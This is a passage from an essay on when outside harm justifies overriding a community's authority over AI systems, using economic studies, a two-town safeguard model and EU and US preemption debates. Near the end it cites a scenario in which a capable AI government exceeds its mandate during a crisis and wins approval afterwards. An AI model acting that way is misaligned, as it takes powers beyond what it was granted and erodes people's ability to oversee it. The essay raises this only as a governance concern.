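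Counties do not split at random, and a fast-growing district might both break away and produce more sewage. To check for this, Lipscomb and Mobarak pretended that the splits had happened earlier than they did, and found no statistically significant effect. This is only weak reassurance, because the imaginary borders still came with about 2% more pollution per crossing, and the margin of error was wide enough to include the estimate for the real borders. A better check, which controlled for the decision to split and used only differences in how far the borders moved, found a larger effect of around 5% per crossing. The evidence that borders increase pollution is good, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

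Sigman studied a change in authority within fixed borders in the United States. The Clean Water Act of 1972 set national standards, but the federal government lets states take over issuing and enforcing pollution permits, and states did so at different times. Sigman compared water quality at 501 stations between 1973 and 1995. An index of water quality just downstream of a state border was 4% lower when the upstream state had taken over permitting. Because the policy changed in the upstream state, the downstream state's own decisions are unlikely to explain the drop. But the result depends on using summer readings. With annual averages the drop is 2%, which Sigman could not distinguish from chance.

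Sigman put the damage at $17 million in 1983, using a survey of what households would pay for rivers clean enough for boating, fishing or swimming. Another study had put the Act's total benefits at $11 billion a year. Sigman notes that if the rules required more pollution control than was worthwhile, some of the extra pollution may have been a net gain. A measured spillover shows that outsiders lost something, but finding out whether everyone together was worse off takes a separate calculation.

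If new borders increase pollution, removing them should reduce it. *The environmental and economic consequences of internalizing border spillovers*, from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC), describes a test using more than 3,000 mergers of Chinese townships between 2002 and 2008. When a merger left a polluting firm in the middle of a township instead of at its edge, the firm's subsidies fell and its effective tax rate rose. Land prices and new housing increased near the old border. This supports the Brazilian result, since anything peculiar to districts that wanted to split is unlikely to apply to townships that merged.

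Air pollution is harder to trace than pollution in a river, so Hatfield and Kosec, in *Local Environmental Quality and Inter-jurisdictional Spillovers*, compared whole metropolitan areas in the United States. Pollution might affect how many local governments an area has, so they used only the differences in that number that came from natural topography. Areas with more governments had worse air, which lowered house values by at least 3%. This design measures the total harm from dividing authority, but it can't identify which town harmed which. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, describe a less direct approach, which is to look for governments that adjust their policies in response to their neighbours'. This is weaker evidence of harm, because towns copy each other for many reasons.

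### Tracing guns

When police recover a gun after a crime, they can often trace it to the state it came from. Knight (2013), in *State Gun Policy and Cross-State Externalities*, used these traces to show that guns tend to flow from states with weak gun laws to states with strict ones, especially when the states are near each other. This direction is important evidence that people moving house with their guns don't explain the flow, because they would carry guns both ways. *Firearm laws and illegal firearm flow between US states* (2020) found about two and a half times as many transfers between adjacent states as between non-adjacent ones, and 65% fewer for every extra 1,000 kilometres.

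A trace identifies where a gun came from, but it doesn't show that cutting off that source would have prevented the crime, since the criminal might have bought a gun somewhere else. Traces also cover only the guns that police recover and manage to trace, and the first sale may have been years ago. Vital City's *New York's Iron Pipeline Problem* reports that the average gun traced in New York in 2022 had first been sold almost nine years earlier, down from almost twelve in 2019. A shorter gap is often a sign of trafficking, but nine years is still enough time for a gun to have had several owners.

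In AI, tracing is most useful where a community keeps no records, as when people run deepfake models on their own computers. An investigator would have to start from a picture and work back to the model that produced it. The investigator would also have to consider whether the picture's maker could have used a different model. Someone who wants fake pictures of a film star can probably find another model, but if the target is a private person with a few thousand followers, there may be only one model that can produce them.

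### Visible and hidden car trackers

Lojack is a small radio transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. Starting in 2001, Ford installed it in certain new models in four Mexican states. Its distributors advertised which models had it, so thieves knew which cars to avoid even though they could not see the device. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' theft reports from 1999 to 2004 to see what thieves did instead.

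Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48%, from about 247 a year to 128. But in states without the programme, thefts of the same models rose by 52%, or about 22 cars a year. So 18% of the reduction had moved elsewhere. Thefts rose by 156% in states within 320 kilometres, while the increase further away was too small to distinguish from chance. Gonzalez-Navarro thinks thieves were supplying a market for parts, which would explain why they looked for the same models elsewhere.

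The 18% figure leaves out thefts of other models. Gonzalez-Navarro estimates that these also rose in the outside states, by 42 a year, but the standard error is 49, so the true change could easily be zero. If the increase was 42, outsiders suffered 64 extra thefts a year, and the displaced share was 54%.

Gonzalez-Navarro measured Lojack's effects by comparing theft risk in each group of cars with that group's own past. Theft risk fell to 0.52 of its old level for protected cars and rose to 1.52 times its old level for the same models elsewhere. Researchers often compare places that adopted a policy with places that didn't, which here would have suggested that Lojack cut thefts by 66%, since 0.52 divided by 1.52 is about 0.34. That figure overstates the 48% drop for protected cars because it counts the harm to outsiders as part of the device's benefit.

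In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied the effects of Lojack, a hidden tracking device for cars, in the United States. Because thieves could not tell which cars had a Lojack, it made its owner's car no less likely to be stolen than the car next to it, and any fall in theft benefited everyone who parked nearby. They found one fewer theft a year for every three devices in central cities, according to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. Owners and their insurers received less than 10% of the total benefit.

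A similar device therefore harmed outsiders in Mexico and helped them in the United States. The two countries differ in other ways, but Gonzalez-Navarro's explanation is convincing: the effect depends on whether thieves can tell which cars have the device. The same could apply to AI. If one forum advertises its AI scam filter, scammers can move to a forum without one. But if any of a hundred forums might have a filter and scammers can't tell which, some scammers may give up.

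### Share, size and trend

Three quantities from studies like these are relevant to whether a community should keep its authority. One is the *outside share*, the fraction of the total harm that falls on outsiders. If *H*<sub>in</sub> is the harm to members and *H*<sub>out</sub> the harm to everyone else, the share is *H*<sub>out</sub> / (*H*<sub>in</sub> + *H*<sub>out</sub>). A town that suffers most of the harm from its AI system has good reason to fix it, but if 90% of the harm falls on outsiders, the town's voters may never notice it.

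The *size per outsider* is *H*<sub>out</sub> divided by the number of outsiders affected. Sigman's $17 million was spread over so many households that each lost very little, whereas somebody lost a car in each of the 22 extra thefts in Mexico. A few people may suffer most of the harm, which an average would not show, so it helps to know the worst cases too.

The *trend* is how the harm changes as more communities adopt the same rule, so a trial in a single community can't measure it. In Brazil, each extra border added about 3% to pollution, and a typical stretch between two stations crossed eight borders. If the increases compound, eight crossings mean 27% more pollution. In Sigman's data, by contrast, there was no detectable further effect when the next state upstream had also taken over its permits, probably because the river had cleared that state's pollution by then. With displacement,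 as more states protect their cars, thieves may concentrate on the few states that don't, so the harm per outsider rises even as the number of outsiders falls.

### A test for an AI system

Suppose a town's AI assistant recommends plumbers, roofers and other tradespeople. The town wants to let it also warn residents about bad ones by name, relying on what other residents have reported. Some warnings will be false, and many of the tradespeople live elsewhere. The town could measure the spillover like this:

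1. Before changing the rule, define the harm and the outsiders. Here the harm is a false and damaging statement about a named tradesperson, and an outsider is one who lives outside the town. Settling this early stops anyone from choosing a flattering definition later.
2. Log whom each answer is *about*. Ordinary logs record who asked the question, and that is usually a resident. It is enough to record whether the tradesperson is local, because a permanent file of named outsiders would put them at further risk.
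3. Collect several months of data before and after the change, both in the town and in comparison towns that keep the old rule. The comparison towns should be far enough away that the new rule doesn't affect them. If several towns plan to adopt it, they should draw lots for the starting dates, so that an update to the underlying model doesn't coincide with the change everywhere.
4. Have someone independent of the town check a random sample of answers for false statements.
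5. Accept complaints from people without a resident's account and check a sample of them. Also contact some of the outsiders whom the sampled answers mention, since those who don't know about a false warning will never complain.
6. Repeat the measurements as more towns adopt the rule.

The numbers in this example are invented:

| False statements per month | About residents | About outsiders |
|---|---|---|
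| Town, before the change | 20 | 30 |
| Town, after the change | 70 | 200 |
| Increase in the town | 50 | 170 |
| Increase in distant comparison towns | 10 | 10 |
| Effect of the rule | 40 | 160 |

The comparison towns had 10 more false statements of each kind, perhaps because the developer updated the model, so the town subtracts those from its own increase. Of the 200 extra false statements that remain, 160 are about outsiders, an outside share of 80%. If each one costs its victim $50 in lost work, outsiders lose $8,000 a month and residents lose $2,000. Divided evenly among 40 outsiders, the $8,000 comes to $200 each. But if half the statements about outsiders concern one roofer, the roofer loses $4,000 and the others lose about $100 each.

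The choice of comparison matters as much as it did in Mexico. Suppose the assistants in adjacent towns repeat the false warnings, so that their false statements about outsiders rise by 90. If the town used those neighbours for comparison, it would subtract 90 instead of 10 and find an effect of 80, half the true figure. Sample size matters too, because if auditors checked only one answer in ten, the count of 200 false statements about outsiders would rest on 20 cases, and chance alone could move the estimate by 80 or 90 either way.

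Suppose three towns adopt the rule and the extra false statements about outsiders reach 720 a month. That is 240 per town instead of 160, so a rule that looked tolerable in one town does more harm per town as it spreads.

### Who should have to prove what

When harm is frequent and visible, as in this example, anyone who wants to limit the town's authority should have to show that the harm is more likely than not. Otherwise people could delay a decision just by complaining. But the town holds the logs, so it should have to let the other side examine them.

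Rare catastrophes call for a different rule, because a record without disasters is weak evidence of safety. If a disaster has not happened in *n* independent trials, its probability per trial could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. If 1,000 hobby groups ran chemistry models without safeguards for a year and nothing went wrong, the risk could still be 0.3% per group per year, or an average of three disasters a year among them. Better evidence would come from near misses, or from experts who try to get usable instructions for a weapon out of the model. If the experts succeed, the group should have to show that the risk is acceptably low before it shares the model. Critics should still have to identify a credible route to disaster first, since anyone can imagine one and nobody can prove that it is impossible. They should not have to show that the disaster is likely,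 because a 1% chance of killing thousands of people is reason enough to step in.

Harm can also be spread too thinly for anyone to complain. If an AI system wastes ten cents' worth of time for each of 20 million people, it does $2 million of damage, but no one loses enough to sue. Small effects are also hard to detect, because halving the smallest effect a study can find takes about four times as much data. Even with almost 6,000 readings, Lipscomb and Mobarak's basic estimate of 3.2% per border had a margin of error from about zero to more than 6%. In such cases, individuals should not have to prove their own losses. A regulator or research group should be able to rely on a sound estimate of the total, which the community can then try to rebut. If the community responds with a study that found no significant effect, it should also have to say how large an effect the study could have missed.

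Victims sometimes don't know they have been harmed, as is probably true of many women in the deepfake models. A roofer may never learn why customers stopped calling. An absence of complaints is therefore almost no evidence that a system is harmless. If only 8 of the 160 false statements in the invented example led to a complaint, each complaint would represent 20 false statements. The investigation has to start from what the system produced, and usually only the community has those records. If it refuses to keep or share them, a higher authority should be free to assume that the harm is near the top of the plausible range. A forum run by volunteers can't audit everything, but it could save a small random sample of outputs each month. This still wouldn't cover people who run models on their own computers and answer to no one, because investigators would have only the pictures that happen to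 be found.

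## Weighing local fit against outside harm

An outside share of 80%, as in the example of the town's AI assistant, is a good reason to doubt the town's authority over the assistant. It isn't decisive, though, because a rule written for several towns will suit some of them badly. Economists have weighed outside harm against poor local fit since the 1950s. In their simplest models, a common rule does better than local choice once spillovers pass a certain level. That level depends on how much the communities' wishes differ and on how well the common authority decides.

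### Choosing a community by moving to it

Paul Samuelson and Richard Musgrave had concluded that no market could set the right level of spending on public services. A government that provides police protection to everyone can't learn how much people want it from what they buy, as a shop can, and residents who expect to pay according to how much they want a service have a reason to understate it. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, replied that people reveal their wishes about local services by choosing where to live. A family leaving the city compares the schools, parks, parking and taxes of several suburbs and moves to the one it likes best. With enough suburbs to choose from, each fills up with people who want roughly what it provides.

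Tiebout's argument assumes that people can move freely, know what each community offers, have many communities to choose from and don't have to live near a job. It also assumes that each community has an ideal size (he imagines a town whose 500-yard beach suits 13,000 people) and tries to reach it. Finally, it assumes that no community's services affect people in another.

Online communities meet some of these conditions better than the suburbs of the 1950s did. Changing forums takes minutes, where members work doesn't limit their choice, and the number of forums is almost unlimited. They meet the condition about knowledge less well, since few members know what instructions their forum's AI moderator follows. They meet the condition about spillovers even less well, because anyone can copy a post from one forum to many other places.

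Tiebout knew that it was unrealistic, even for suburbs, to assume that one town's services don't affect its neighbours. A town gains when its neighbour sprays trees against Dutch elm disease, and loses when its neighbour's policing is poor. Tiebout thought that "some form of integration may be indicated" where such effects are important enough, and gave the state police and the FBI as examples. The problem shrinks when adjacent towns want similar things, as in the prosperous suburbs along Philadelphia's Main Line. Forums can't rely on this similarity, because their members' posts can easily reach people with opposite norms.

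The result is fragile even without spillovers. Bewley (1981), in *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, showed that a rigorous version holds only under special assumptions that make public services essentially private goods. Under more general assumptions, there may be no stable arrangement, or people may settle into one that could be changed to benefit some without harming anyone. The evidence on whether people move as the theory predicts is mixed. Agrawal and colleagues describe one study in which people moved into areas where toxic pollution had fallen, and another in which communities grew more alike over time, although sorting should have made them less alike. The freedom to leave is therefore not a reliable way to find the right rule.

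### Oates's theorem

Wallace Oates's decentralisation theorem of 1972 compares letting each community choose the level of a service that is best for its own residents with having a central government impose the same level everywhere. If the service affects only the community that provides it, and central provision is no cheaper, local choice is always at least as good. This is because any community could choose the uniform level if that were best for its residents, and would gain by choosing a different level if that were better. The result doesn't depend on anyone moving between communities.

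The proof fails when there are spillovers. Local choice produces too few safeguards for outsiders, while a uniform rule gives some communities more safeguards than they want and others fewer.

The theorem's doubtful assumption is that a central government must treat everyone alike. Governments build different roads in different places, and an AI developer can easily give each community a different system prompt. The better defence of the assumption is that the centre doesn't know what each community wants. Koethenbuerger (2007), in *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"*, points out that asking may not help, because a community that expects to pay for other people's services has a reason to misreport its wishes. If a developer asked forums how much they cared about outsiders' privacy and set their rules accordingly, many would give whichever answer got them the loosest rules.

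### Two towns and their safeguards

Besley and Coate (2003), in *Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods*, studied the choice with a model of two districts. Simpson (2020) works through the model in lecture slides of the same title. Besley and Coate made the model for services such as roads and parks, but it also fits safeguards on an AI system.

Imagine two towns, each with an AI assistant that recommends tradespeople. Each town pays staff to check the answers for false statements. Let *g* be what a town spends on checking each month, in thousands of dollars. Some of each assistant's statements are about people in the other town, so checking in either town protects residents of both. The residents of town *i*, whose neighbour is town *j*, value the two towns' safeguards at

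*m*<sub>i</sub> [(1 − *k*) ln *g*<sub>i</sub> + *k* ln *g*<sub>j</sub>]

and subtract what they pay in tax. Here *m* is how much a town cares about safeguards. The spillover is *k*, the weight people put on their neighbour's safeguards. It runs from 0, when only their own town's checking matters to them, to ½, when both towns' checking matters equally. The logarithm, ln, gives each doubling of the budget the same benefit, so the first thousand dollars does much more good than the tenth.

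A town that decides for itself goes on spending until one more unit of checking is worth exactly its cost, *p*, to the town's own residents. One more unit is worth *m*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *k*)/*g*<sub>i</sub> to them, and setting that equal to *p* gives the town's choice. The other two formulas come from the same calculation with both towns' benefits included:

- Local choice: *g*<sub>i</sub> = *m*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *k*)/*p*
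- Best uniform rule: *g* = (*m*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub>)/2*p* in both towns
- Best tailored rule: *g*<sub>i</sub> = [*m*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *k*) + *m*<sub>j</sub>*k*]/*p*

The tailored rule differs from local choice only by the term *m*<sub>j</sub>*k*, the neighbour's benefit. The uniform rule doesn't depend on *k*.

Suppose *p* = 1, and one town is cautious (*m* = 3) while the other is relaxed (*m* = 1). The total surplus is the benefit to both towns minus the cost of all the checking. In each pair of spending figures, the cautious town comes first.

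| | Spending, *k* = 0.1 | Surplus, *k* = 0.1 | Spending, *k* = 0.3 | Surplus, *k* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local choice | 2.7 and 0.9 | −0.95 | 2.1 and 0.7 | −1.59 |
| Uniform rule | 2 and 2 | −1.23 | 2 and 2 | −1.23 |
| Best tailored rule | 2.8 and 1.2 | −0.90 | 2.4 and 1.6 | −1.15 |

The first entry, for example, comes from adding up how much both towns care about each budget. The total is 3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 2.8 for the cautious town's budget and 1 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.2 for the relaxed town's. The surplus is therefore 2.8 ln 2.7 + 1.2 ln 0.9 − 3.6, or −0.95.

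Only the differences between the totals matter, because the zero point is arbitrary. If *g* were in hundreds of dollars instead of thousands, with costs and surplus still in thousands, every total would rise by the same 9.21. The minus signs therefore don't mean that the safeguards do more harm than good. At *k* = 0.1, the total is 0.28 higher under local choice than under the uniform rule, or about $280 a month. At *k* = 0.3, it is about $360 a month higher under the uniform rule. The two are equal when *k* is about 0.197.

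At the threshold, where *k* is 0.197, about 42% of the benefit from the relaxed town's checking goes to its neighbour, compared with 8% of the benefit from the cautious town's. So in this example local choice can be better even when two-fifths of the benefit of one town's safeguards, or of the harm from lacking them, falls on outsiders, because the uniform rule fits both towns poorly. If the relaxed town cared twice as much about safeguards, with *m* = 2, the threshold would drop to about 0.13. If the towns cared equally, the uniform rule would be better with any spillover at all.

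The tailored rule is never worse than the other two, but at *k* = 0.1 it beats local choice by less than $50 a month, because even a perfect authority can't add much when spillovers are small. At *k* = 0.3 the difference is about $440, though a subsidy for checking could also bring the towns closer to the best levels while leaving the decision to them.

A higher total also doesn't mean that both towns gain. At *k* = 0.3, replacing local choice with the uniform rule makes the cautious town about $940 a month better off and the relaxed town $580 worse off. The tailored rule, with its costs split equally, leaves the relaxed town $680 worse off. In *Centralized and decentralized provision of public goods*, Feidler and Staal (2008) found a similar conflict between districts that differ in size instead of taste. A benevolent central government that could tailor its spending produced the highest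 total, yet the larger district sometimes voted against it. If every community has a veto, some worthwhile common rules will fail. One community's refusal or its neighbour's enthusiasm is therefore weak evidence of whether a common rule is a good one.

### When one town's representative decides

So far the central authority has been benevolent, counting a benefit to either town equally. Besley and Coate replaced it with a legislature of elected representatives. In one version, each town's representative has an even chance of gaining control and setting both budgets. The towns split the bill equally, so whoever is in control pays only half the price of any checking. A representative with the same tastes as the voters in town *i* will spend 2*m*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *k*)/*p* at home and 2*m*<sub>i</sub>*k*/*p* in the other town.

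At *k* = 0.3, the outcomes are:

| Who decides | Cautious town's checking | Relaxed town's checking | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious town's representative | 4.2 | 1.8 | −1.62 |
| Relaxed town's representative | 0.6 | 1.4 | −2.69 |
| Average of the two | 2.4 | 1.6 | −2.15 |

The average surplus is −2.15, well below the −1.59 that the towns get when they decide separately and ignore each other. Central control now becomes worthwhile at about 0.38, up from 0.197. Even two towns with identical tastes should keep separate control until *k* reaches about 0.32, whereas under a benevolent authority they should merge the decision at any positive spillover.

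One problem is misallocation. The representative in control spends too much at home because the neighbour pays half, and cares about the neighbour's safeguards only as far as they protect people at home. The other is uncertainty, since neither town knows in advance whose representative will win. In the table, average spending is 2.4 and 1.6, the same as under the best tailored rule, and this is true for any *k*. All of the loss therefore comes from swings between too much and too little spending. Simpson asks whether the average is what matters in the long run, since power may change hands many times. For these safeguards it isn't, because a year with a budget of 0.6 followed by a year with 4.2 protects people less well than two years at 2.4, as extra staff in the second year can't restore the business that a roofer lost in the first.

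Besley and Coate also considered a cooperative legislature, in which the representatives choose whatever maximizes their joint surplus. Cooperation does not solve the problem, because it changes whom the voters want to elect. Without spillovers, each town pays half the cost of its own checking and gets all the benefit, so its voters do best by electing a representative who cares twice as much about safeguards as they do. Spending in both towns is then twice the best level.

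With larger spillovers, the towns shift their choice of delegate in opposite directions. At *k* = 0.3, the relaxed town expects its neighbour to push spending up, and does best by electing someone who doesn't value safeguards at all. The cautious town still elects someone who cares about them twice as much as its voters do. If such candidates exist, the two delegates agree on budgets of 4.2 and 1.8, the same as if the cautious town's representative had decided alone. The total, −1.62, is slightly worse than under local choice. A platform that asked its forums to send delegates to a council on AI moderation could create the same incentive to choose delegates with more extreme views than their members, even if the delegates got along.

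These legislatures are deliberately simple, and real central authorities have courts, constitutions and civil servants that may restrain them. Different decisions can also be made at different levels. Janeba and Wilson (2010), in *Optimal Fiscal Federalism in the Presence of Tax Competition*, modelled regions that provide many services and cut taxes to attract investment from one another, under a central government that favours whichever regions control it. In their main model, the regions should always keep some services. A region that pays for only a few services needs a low tax rate, so competition does little damage, whereas the centre distributes every service it controls unequally. In a variant where regions can add to what the centre provides, full centralisation can be best if the coalition in power has little ability to favour its members. Janeba and Wilson think the case for keeping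 some services local is stronger with tax competition than with spillovers, so their result doesn't apply directly here. But dividing authority service by service makes sense for AI systems too. A town could set the tone of its own assistant, for example, while a higher authority sets the rules for storing outsiders' emails.

### How far to trust the thresholds

The logarithm exaggerates the harm from total neglect, because ln *g* falls without limit as *g* approaches zero. When *k* is very small, the representative in control spends almost nothing on the neighbour's safeguards, and the resulting loss in the model is almost infinite. A town with nobody checking its AI assistant might suffer a good deal of harm, but not an infinite amount. The model therefore makes a selfish central authority look much worse at low spillovers than it would really be.

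To test how much this matters, we can replace ln *g* with 2√*g*, which is zero when there are no safeguards. With the same two towns, the threshold rises from 0.197 to about 0.24 for the benevolent uniform rule and from 0.38 to about 0.45 for the legislature. The legislature's threshold rises even though neglect now does less harm, because the benefits of extra checking shrink more slowly and the representative in control overspends by more. A worse central authority still needs a larger spillover to justify it, but the exact thresholds change with the function used, so nobody should compare a measured spillover with 0.197 as if it were a legal limit.

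The advantage of local choice doesn't always shrink steadily as spillovers grow, either. In Koethenbuerger's model, a neighbour's safeguards partly substitute for a town's own. If a town spends *g*<sub>i</sub> and its neighbour spends *g*<sub>j</sub>, the town gets the protection of *g*<sub>i</sub> + *αg*<sub>j</sub>, where *α* is the strength of the spillover. For two towns with tastes of 7 and 2 and the square-root curve, local choice beats the uniform rule by 12.5 units with no spillover and by about 13.0 when *α* is 0.05.

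This happens because the cautious town spends so heavily when it decides for itself. With no spillover, the two towns together spend 53 units under local choice and 40.5 under the uniform rule, so when a small share of each town's protection begins to reach the other, more protection spills over under local choice. Koethenbuerger describes this as spillovers reducing the difference between central and local welfare. Central welfare is already the lower of the two at that point, so it falls further behind. The effect requires benefits that tail off more slowly than the logarithm's, so it can't occur in the first version of the two-town example. It also never reverses the ranking, because it appears only where local choice is already better. A small rise in spillover therefore doesn't always strengthen the case for central control, but a large enough spillover still favours the uniform rule.

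### What the model leaves out

The model adds up gains and losses, so a small saving for many people can outweigh a grave injury to one. Suppose the relaxed town's thin checking lets through a false accusation that ruins a roofer in the next town. If the relaxed town's residents save enough in tax, the total may still favour local choice. Many people would accept this for a minor error in a restaurant's opening hours, but not for a sexual deepfake or a false accusation of a crime. A theologian quoted in *Bringing Religious Values Into Design* (2025), which compares how theologians and engineers think about software, made the related point that subsidiarity is more than decentralisation, and that some ethical values have to hold across a whole system. A right against such harms works as a constraint, ruling out certain options before anyone compares the totals of the rest.

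The totals also depend on willingness to pay. If *m* is in dollars, a rich town may have a higher *m* than a poor one simply because its residents have more to spend, and the best rule will then favour the rich town's wishes. Giving more weight to poorer people's dollars would reduce this problem, but somebody has to choose the weights.

Time is missing as well. A town can usually hire more checkers next month, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Suppose a community wants to publish a model that would bring $1,000 of benefit a month for a year. There is a 10% chance that it is unsafe and would do $8,000 of harm a month to outsiders, and one month's use or testing would settle the question. These are the expected results:

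- Publish now, with no way to withdraw the model: $12,000 − 0.1 × $96,000 = $2,400.
- Test privately for a month, then publish only if it is safe: 0.9 × $11,000 = $9,900.
- Publish now, and withdraw it after a month if it is unsafe: 0.9 × $12,000 − 0.1 × $7,000 = $10,100.

The community should publish the model straight away if it can withdraw it later, but otherwise it should wait, even though publishing has a positive expected value. A single-period analysis treats these cases the same, so it understates the case for limiting local authority over irreversible choices. Central decisions can be irreversible too, and when every community makes the same mistake at once, there is no unaffected community to compare them with.

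The model's most serious problem is that it measures both towns' tastes on one scale. This is reasonable when the towns disagree about how many checkers to hire, but much less so when a congregation thinks an AI-generated image is blasphemous and an art forum thinks banning it is an attack on free expression. Small errors in the comparison can change the answer. If *k* is 0.15, local choice is better when the relaxed town's *m* is 1, but the uniform rule is better when it is 2. Three Supreme Court justices in the California pork case thought judges couldn't make such comparisons at all.

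Tiebout suggested a stricter test that avoids them. Merging towns is justified on ordinary economic grounds only if people get more of some service, and no less of any other, at the same total cost. If one town would get less police protection from a metropolitan force than from its own, we can't show on economic grounds alone that the merger is worthwhile. The uniform rule for AI safeguards at *k* = 0.3 would probably fail this test, because it slightly reduces the cautious town's own checking and raises total spending from 2.8 to 4.

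Measuring *k* raises a related problem. Tiebout observed that supporters of a defence budget want defence for themselves and also judge that everyone else should want it. People often feel the same about moral rules for AI. If the cautious town disapproves of its neighbour's assistant, its residents may report a strong interest in the neighbour's safeguards even if no false statement reaches them. Counting that disapproval as a spillover would bring back Sen's problem of nosy preferences, so *k* should exclude it.

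Finally, people may value deciding for themselves, apart from what they decide. At *k* = 0.3, the uniform rule's advantage is about $360 a month. If residents of the two towns would together give up more than that to keep local control, local choice is better. The model also covers only one decision at a time, but giving up one can make it easier to lose the next. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* describes two ways this could happen under a highly capable AI government. Local legislatures might see how well it performs and hand over more of their work, each time by a proper vote. Or it might exceed its mandate during a pandemic or a financial collapse, and perform so well that people approve the expansion afterwards.

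## Whether a higher authority would do better: European and American experience

In the two-town example, a self-interested legislature did worse than local choice unless spillovers were large. The case for overruling a community must therefore show both that the community harms outsiders and that the higher authority would do better. The European Union must pass a written test before it acts in place of its member states. The United States has no similar test, and since December 2025 its federal government has been trying to override state AI laws while having very little AI law of its own.

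### The European test

Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union allows the Union to act on subjects outside its exclusive power only if the member states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim themselves, whether nationally or through their regions and towns, and if the Union can achieve it better because of the scale or effects of the action. Suppose towns across a country run AI assistants that spread false warnings about tradespeople elsewhere, and the towns won't stop. This meets the first condition. But if the national regulator has six inspectors for 3,000 towns and no right to see their logs, it would hardly do better, so the second condition fails.

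The Union is supposed to give evidence that it would do better than its member states. The Jean Monnet Program's *Teaching Material* quotes a requirement to back this claim with "qualitative or, wherever possible, quantitative indicators", and includes a question for law students about what form these might take. The outside share and the harm per outsider would be good indicators. In practice the reasoning can be very thin. The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals with the point in one sentence near the end of its preamble, and much of that sentence repeats the treaty.

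National parliaments have eight weeks to object to a draft law by sending an opinion explaining why it fails the test. Each of the EU's 27 members has two votes, for a total of 54. Under the "yellow card" procedure, if a third of the votes go against a draft (a quarter for policing and criminal justice), the European Commission, which proposes nearly all EU laws, must review it. The Commission may then keep, change or withdraw the draft, but it must give reasons. Under the "orange card" procedure, if more than half the votes go against an ordinary law and the Commission persists, 55% of the governments or a majority in the European Parliament can reject the law immediately.

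The system began in December 2009, and in its first fifteen years parliaments produced three yellow cards and no orange ones. In 2012 they objected to a proposal on the right to strike in cross-border disputes, with 19 votes, one more than they needed. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said that it passed the subsidiarity test and only lacked political support. In 2013 they objected to a proposal for a European prosecutor for fraud against the EU budget. The Commission kept the proposal, and in 2017 twenty governments went ahead without the others. In 2016 they objected to a proposal that workers sent temporarily to another country by their employer should get the same pay as local workers. The Commission kept this proposal too, and it became law in 2018.

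Ten of the eleven countries that objected in 2016 were in central and eastern Europe, where firms win contracts abroad partly by paying lower wages. Their parliaments may have sincerely thought the matter was a national one, but wages very likely influenced them too. The Commission also had a strong reply, since posting a worker abroad crosses a border by definition. Communities that object to a higher authority's AI rule will often have similarly mixed motives.

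The Court of Justice can strike down a law for failing the test, but it has never done so. Judges ask only whether lawmakers made an obvious mistake. In the Vodafone case of 2010, mobile operators challenged a cap on what customers paid for calls made abroad. The Court accepted that the Union could regulate the retail price because it was closely tied to the wholesale prices that operators charge one another. The judges' caution is understandable, because deciding whether the Union would do better requires a forecast, which lawmakers are usually better placed to make. As far as outsiders can see, the test mostly requires lawmakers to explain why the Union should act. It may have more effect than the record suggests, because nobody can count the weak proposals that the Commission's own lawyers stopped before publication.

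### Pelkmans's version of the test

The economist Jacques Pelkmans has tried to turn the treaty's wording into a procedure, the functional subsidiarity test, which Pelkmans, Sjef Ederveen and George Gelauff discuss in *Assessing subsidiarity*. It goes roughly like this:

1. Check that the Union shares power over the subject with its members.
2. Look for a reason to act together. This could be spillovers across borders, or economies of scale, meaning that one large programme would be cheaper or better than many small ones.
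3. If there is a reason, ask whether governments could deal with the problem by voluntary cooperation, and whether their promises would be credible.
4. Move the decision to the Union only if they would not be.
5. Even then, leave as much of the implementation, monitoring and enforcement as possible to the member states.

Pelkmans's most useful addition is the step about cooperation, which the treaty's wording doesn't mention. A government's promise is credible when others can check whether it has been kept and when the government wouldn't gain too much by breaking it. Two towns that promise to reduce false statements about each other's residents can exchange samples of their logs every month, and each has a reason to keep its promise because the other can retaliate. Websites that agree not to host deepfake models can check on one another even more easily, because their listings are public.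 But a single site that refuses to join could attract everyone the others turn away. Cooperation may well be enough for the towns but probably isn't for the websites, even if each outsider suffers the same harm in both cases.

Pelkmans also insists that the subsidiarity test works in both directions. It can show that a power belongs in Brussels, although politicians tend to use it to argue for taking powers back. By the same logic, a power should return to the member states once the reason for sharing it has gone.

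The search for spillovers is the weak point, because if a spillover of any size counts, nearly every decision goes to the central authority. European environmental policy has drifted in this direction. Ederveen, Gelauff and Pelkmans also examine government failure in Brussels as well as in the member states.

Many scholars think subsidiarity is too vague to bind anyone. Jachtenfuchs and Krisch (2016) see its appeal as a starting point but acknowledge that it is indeterminate. *Shared regulatory regimes* makes a similar point about the treaties, whose "very general substantive criteria" leave a lot of room for politics. People who want more power in Brussels and people who want less can both cite Article 5(3). The complaint is fair if subsidiarity is supposed to stop a determined majority, but less fair if it is supposed to structure the argument, because the test requires the centre to explain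 itself first and to compare its own likely performance with what the members are doing now.

### A year of American argument over state AI laws

*Preemption* is the American term for federal law overriding state law. Congress can preempt state law within its constitutional powers, which include regulating commerce between states, without first showing that it would do better than the states. A president acting alone has much less power to do so.

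In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes an executive order that President Trump issued after the moratorium failed, on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and it denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the commission has no power to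 preempt state law. Its director, Alan Butler, had already argued that the president has no authority to "eliminate" such laws.

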